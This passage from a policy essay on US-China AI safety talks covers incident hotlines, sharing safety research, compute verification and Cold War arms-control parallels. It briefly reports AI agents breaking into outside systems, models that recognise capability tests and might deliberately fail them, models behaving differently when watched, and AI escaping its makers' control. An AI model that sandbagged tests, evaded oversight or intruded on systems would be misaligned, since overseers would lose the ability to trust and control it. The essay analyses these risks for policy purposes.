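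The new promise also doesn't define its main terms. A drone that picks its own target and destroys one lorry is probably not a "major" operation, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in four seconds counts as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that commanders under wartime pressure could start to rely on such recommendations unless governments specify which decisions humans must make. He says the Chinese army wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its enemies. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, Chinese officials might also wonder how committed Washington is to the principle.

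### What an incident channel needs

The September texts leave open which agencies would run the channel and which events would trigger it. Cold War precedent suggests that filling these gaps could take years. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to tell each other immediately about an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

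A government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents at home. The United States has no federal rule requiring this, and under the White House accord of September, a lab's reports go to its own board. California does require developers to report serious incidents, but it normally allows them 15 days, which is too slow when agents are already inside somebody's network. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations in early 2027 may matter more to the channel than anything the diplomats agree on. China already makes companies register and test their models, so Beijing could probably impose a reporting duty faster.

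The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Washington would have told Beijing about the Hugging Face break-in, which persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown, under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. Neither threshold clearly covers the Australian portal, because it was in a third country.

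A low reporting threshold gives more warning but requires each side to admit more. It could also bury the important messages, since companies have had many small incidents. One solution would be to report minor cases every few months and call immediately about any incident that is still spreading. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that both leaders should be told quickly about any incident involving the systems that control nuclear weapons.

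Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff to answer calls, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes. They would have to work out within hours whether an agent was acting on its own, which machines it was using and how to shut it down. They would also need authority to call their counterparts without waiting for a minister. Calls on ordinary US-China military channels have often gone unanswered. After American jets shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

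Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension if the governments protect sensitive information. Any warning reveals some information. If Washington tells Beijing that an American agent got through a certain kind of security system, Chinese officials learn both what the agent can do and where the system is weak. A short message in a fixed format could limit this, for example by giving the time, the systems affected, a statement that no government ordered the attack, and instructions for blocking the agent, but nothing about the model itself.

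The statement that nobody ordered the attack would be the most valuable part of the message and the hardest to believe, because a government that had ordered one would say the same. In 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to the ship's aid. Soviet officers could check this by watching where the planes went. If Chinese officials were told that a swarm had escaped from a lab in San Francisco, they would need logs or other evidence, and the company's lawyers might not want to hand it over. A record of accurate warnings about small incidents would make the statement easier to believe, which is another reason for the routine reports.

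### AI safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) sets out the most practical plan for the wider dialogue. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does.

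Talks could make AI systems in both countries safer by letting officials and scientists compare ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading a human operator. They could also show each government what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume that it takes none, and will be less willing to take their own.

Sheehan thinks experts can usually tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought hard about a risk, so he doesn't ask either side to trust the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they test for something but can't describe a sensible test, the Americans have learned something useful. This seems right, but officials may understand a risk well without having any power over their country's labs. An American delegation could describe the Commerce Department's tests in detail and still have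 to admit that no federal law requires labs to take them.

Sheehan accepts that sharing safety methods can make a rival's AI more capable, but he would share a method that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. At the ninefold yearly growth assumed earlier, 2% more effective compute equals about three days of progress. Cutting a 15% risk of catastrophe by 25% would lower it to about 11%. Washington should readily accept that exchange, since a catastrophe caused by Chinese AI would kill Americans too.

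For real methods these numbers aren't known in advance, and some have had very different ones. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It began largely as alignment research and became one of the main techniques that turned raw language models into useful products. A government that had shared it early would have given away much more than the three days in this example.

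Sheehan also insists that China must not use the dialogue to offer safety in exchange for chips. Making AI safe takes sustained effort, he argues, and a country that does it as a reluctant concession will do it badly. If that exchange is all Chinese officials want, he would end the dialogue. This is a direct objection to using national power to bargain for safety. It is convincing for research and testing, where an unwilling partner can make only a token effort. It is less convincing for limits that inspectors can check, because they can check a country's data centres even if it admitted them reluctantly.

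### America First and a deal

Brundage and Werner had more confidence in bargaining. In April 2025, when most people in Washington thought an AI deal with China was far-fetched, they argued that Trump's preference for deal-making might make one easier. If his administration no longer cared much about defending a liberal international order, it would have fewer reasons to refuse an agreement on a single shared danger.

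They also think that a world with only one AI superpower is not possible. China has plenty of skilled engineers, and export controls can delay its access to compute but not prevent it. Each tenfold increase in compute gives much less than a tenfold improvement in performance, so the leader can't stay ahead forever just by outspending everyone. If both countries will eventually have very powerful AI, the United States should want China's to be safe.

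Their plan begins with American officials making clear that they don't intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule, because a Party that feared for its survival might cut corners, build up a national champion or bring forward an invasion of Taiwan. They would have the Pentagon add confidence-building measures to an American-led declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 countries had endorsed by then. They also suggest that Washington pay to fix security holes in widely used open-source software, which would protect people everywhere and help show that American leadership isn't aimed at conquest.

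They were right that Trump would deal, but the reassurance has been weaker. In May the White House said in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that it wanted a relationship of "fairness and reciprocity" with China. By September both governments were putting "respect" first in their texts, a word that matters to a Party worried about foreign interference. In his November speech Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity" instead, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The day after the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the two countries could build safeguards together and that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

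### Which research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers that includes Yoshua Bengio, ask which kinds of technical safety work rival states could do together without harming themselves. They distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common aim separately, from collaboration, in which they work jointly. Sheehan's plan is nearly all coordination. They then list four ways in which cooperation can go wrong:

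- It could push forward dangerous AI abilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It could expose national secrets.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in software that both sides use.

The paper concludes that two areas look particularly suitable for cooperation: research on ways to verify that another country is keeping an agreement, and shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for safety work. It is more cautious about testing models for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, since the tests themselves can contain secrets. The paper weighs only the risks of cooperation, so a low-risk area might also bring little benefit.

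These criteria complicate the official dialogue. Bessent promised exchanges on testing advanced models, and Sheehan considers tests for dangerous abilities among the most valuable things to share. But America's most important test of hacking ability is classified, and a good set of questions about pathogens would interest a weapons programme. The two sides could probably share procedures but not questions. For instance, an American tester could explain how to check whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that somebody is watching, without revealing anything about viruses. Such exchanges would also address loss of control, where the two countries' interests are closest.

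Verification looks like the better subject for talks, because no binding limit is possible without it and learning how to count chips gives neither country a stronger model. Neither government has said verification is on the agenda.

American and Chinese scientists already do a good deal of safety research together. They co-write more AI papers than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the United States' main foreign partner on AI safety research. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author.

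### What a binding limit would have to check

A treaty to limit superintelligence would first need its own definition of the term, since American documents now use "SI" to mean any AI. Negotiators could limit the compute used to train a model, the abilities of the finished model, or the use of AI to do AI research. Compute would be by far the easiest to measure. A limit on abilities would depend on tests, which models increasingly recognise and might deliberately fail. A limit on automated research would be hard to inspect because the work can consist of thousands of small experiments, with no single large run to find.

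Compute is physical, so rivals could monitor it. A few factories make nearly all the best chips, and a large cluster needs a great deal of power and cooling. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, so satellite images and electricity records should reveal it. Monitoring could begin at the factories, by recording each chip's serial number in a register. Inspectors could then check that the chips are at their registered locations.

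Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Under one proposed method, a developer regularly saves a copy of the model during training and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, which can't be changed later and reveals nothing about the model. The inspectors later pick a stretch of the training at random, rerun it on machines they trust and check whether the result matches the fingerprint. Random checks can detect even a small amount of cheating. If 5% of the chips at a declared site were secretly doing something else, inspectors who checked 100 chips at random would have only about a 0.6% chance of missing all of them.

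Undeclared chips are much harder to monitor. Washington can trace Nvidia's chips better than Huawei's, but it has not stopped smugglers even with Nvidia's. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would be about 6% of the compute that the Institute for Progress expects China to have at the end of 2026. Spies and electricity records might well reveal one that size today. But if better algorithms keep making compute three times as effective each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips now will need about 3,700 in three years, drawing about five megawatts, which is less than many ordinary data centres use. A compute limit would therefore have to fall every year, or include limits on research into algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. It would work best as a way to gain a few years.

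Monitoring equipment can itself create suspicion. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips contained hidden controls, at a time when American politicians wanted to require exported chips to report their location. Beijing could not be sure that a device reporting a Chinese chip's activity to Washington couldn't also switch the chip off. To trust such devices, the two countries would have to design them together and let each other's engineers take them apart. Bucknall and colleagues' preference for joint work on verification makes most sense here, although their worry about planted weaknesses also applies.

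The inspections would have to cover American labs as well. OpenAI and Anthropic would need to let foreign inspectors, or some third party that both governments accepted, near their most valuable secrets. The two companies also compete with each other, and a leak to a rival in California could hurt them sooner than a leak to China. Neither government has offered such inspections. In the models of a joint pause described earlier, each side must notice cheating quickly, which is impossible without something like them.

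### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Cold War history supports the idea that enemies can agree on safety. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty didn't take effect until 1990, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country's scientists went to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. Brundage and Werner suggest the experiment as a model for AI agreements.

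An AI version could start with each side training an unimportant model at an agreed site and letting the other's scientists try to confirm how much compute it used. Neither would reveal anything about its best systems, and both would find out whether the method works before a treaty depended on it. The nuclear treaty came into force 16 years after it was signed, so it would be sensible to begin these tests long before either side is ready to sign.

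The comparison with nuclear arms control is weaker on what there is to control. Warheads have no civilian use, while the chips that might train a dangerous model also run hospital software and earn their owners money. Private companies, rather than governments, own nearly all the AI, and a model can be copied onto a hard drive. Nuclear deterrence was also fairly stable once each side could destroy the other, since an extra thousand warheads changed little. Many people in Washington believe that an extra year in AI could be decisive, which makes cheating on an agreement far more tempting.

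The danger of losing control of AI could make agreement easier. An AI system that escapes may threaten its maker first, whereas a stored Soviet bomb did not threaten the Soviet government. If both rival governments came to believe this, they would have a stronger reason to stop than the superpowers ever had, because arms control had to restrain weapons that generals were sure they wanted.

The nuclear record also suggests that a country may resist negotiating limits while it is behind. At Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Global Times report on the declaration includes the objection that three-way negotiations now would be neither fair nor realistic, because China's arsenal is far smaller than the other two. A country that is behind in AI could make the same objection to a limit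 that froze it in second place.

### Strength or fear

One reading of 2026 is that American power pushed China to negotiate. The case is strongest for November, when Washington cut Chinese companies off from much of the compute they rent abroad three days before the Shenzhen summit. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but Xi still greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop the spiral of export controls. If she is right, Beijing has a reason to be agreeable about AI safety.

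The earlier dates don't fit as well. The two leaders agreed to hold the dialogue in May, after months of Washington loosening the chip controls and licensing H200 sales. The incident channel was settled in September, well before the new rule. China also didn't have to be pressured into discussing human control, since Xi was already calling for it while Trump wanted to leave things as they were. If the American lead was producing bargaining power, Trump wasn't using it to improve safety.

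Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators said Washington asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. However, the two governments had agreed to the dialogue two months before that.

Shared fear explains the sequence better. Claude Mythos Preview alarmed American officials in April, and in May the two governments agreed to talk, with misuse by criminals and terrorists among their worries. AI agents broke into outside systems over the summer, and in September the governments added a channel for incidents, which Bessent had linked to uncontrolled agents. The only evidence here is the order of events, and officials may have had other motives. Xi has an obvious one, since a slower race would suit the country that is behind. Trump is right about that, but it isn't a reason to refuse, because a measure can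 suit China and still make Americans safer.

But fear has so far produced only measures that involve little sacrifice. Chris McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Someone who wants a larger American lead could take this as support, since Beijing might accept limits if it gave up hope of catching up.

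Cold War history gives that hope mixed support. The hotline and the ban on atmospheric tests both came in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in missiles. Moscow accepted limits on the number of its long-range missiles only in 1972, after it had caught up. The best counterexample is the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union walked out of those talks when new American missiles arrived in Europe in 1983 and signed four years later, but by then it also had a new leader who wanted to spend less on weapons. One side's lead seems compatible with agreements on accidents, but a rival that is behind has usually wanted to catch up before accepting limits on its weapons.

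The two readings also lead to different predictions for 2027. If Beijing is responding to pressure on chips, its position on inspections should soften after 17 February, when Chinese customers of foreign data centres start to lose access. If fear is driving both governments, progress should follow the next serious incident, whatever happens to the chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December, and the trade truce runs out in January, so a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks before either reading can be properly tested.
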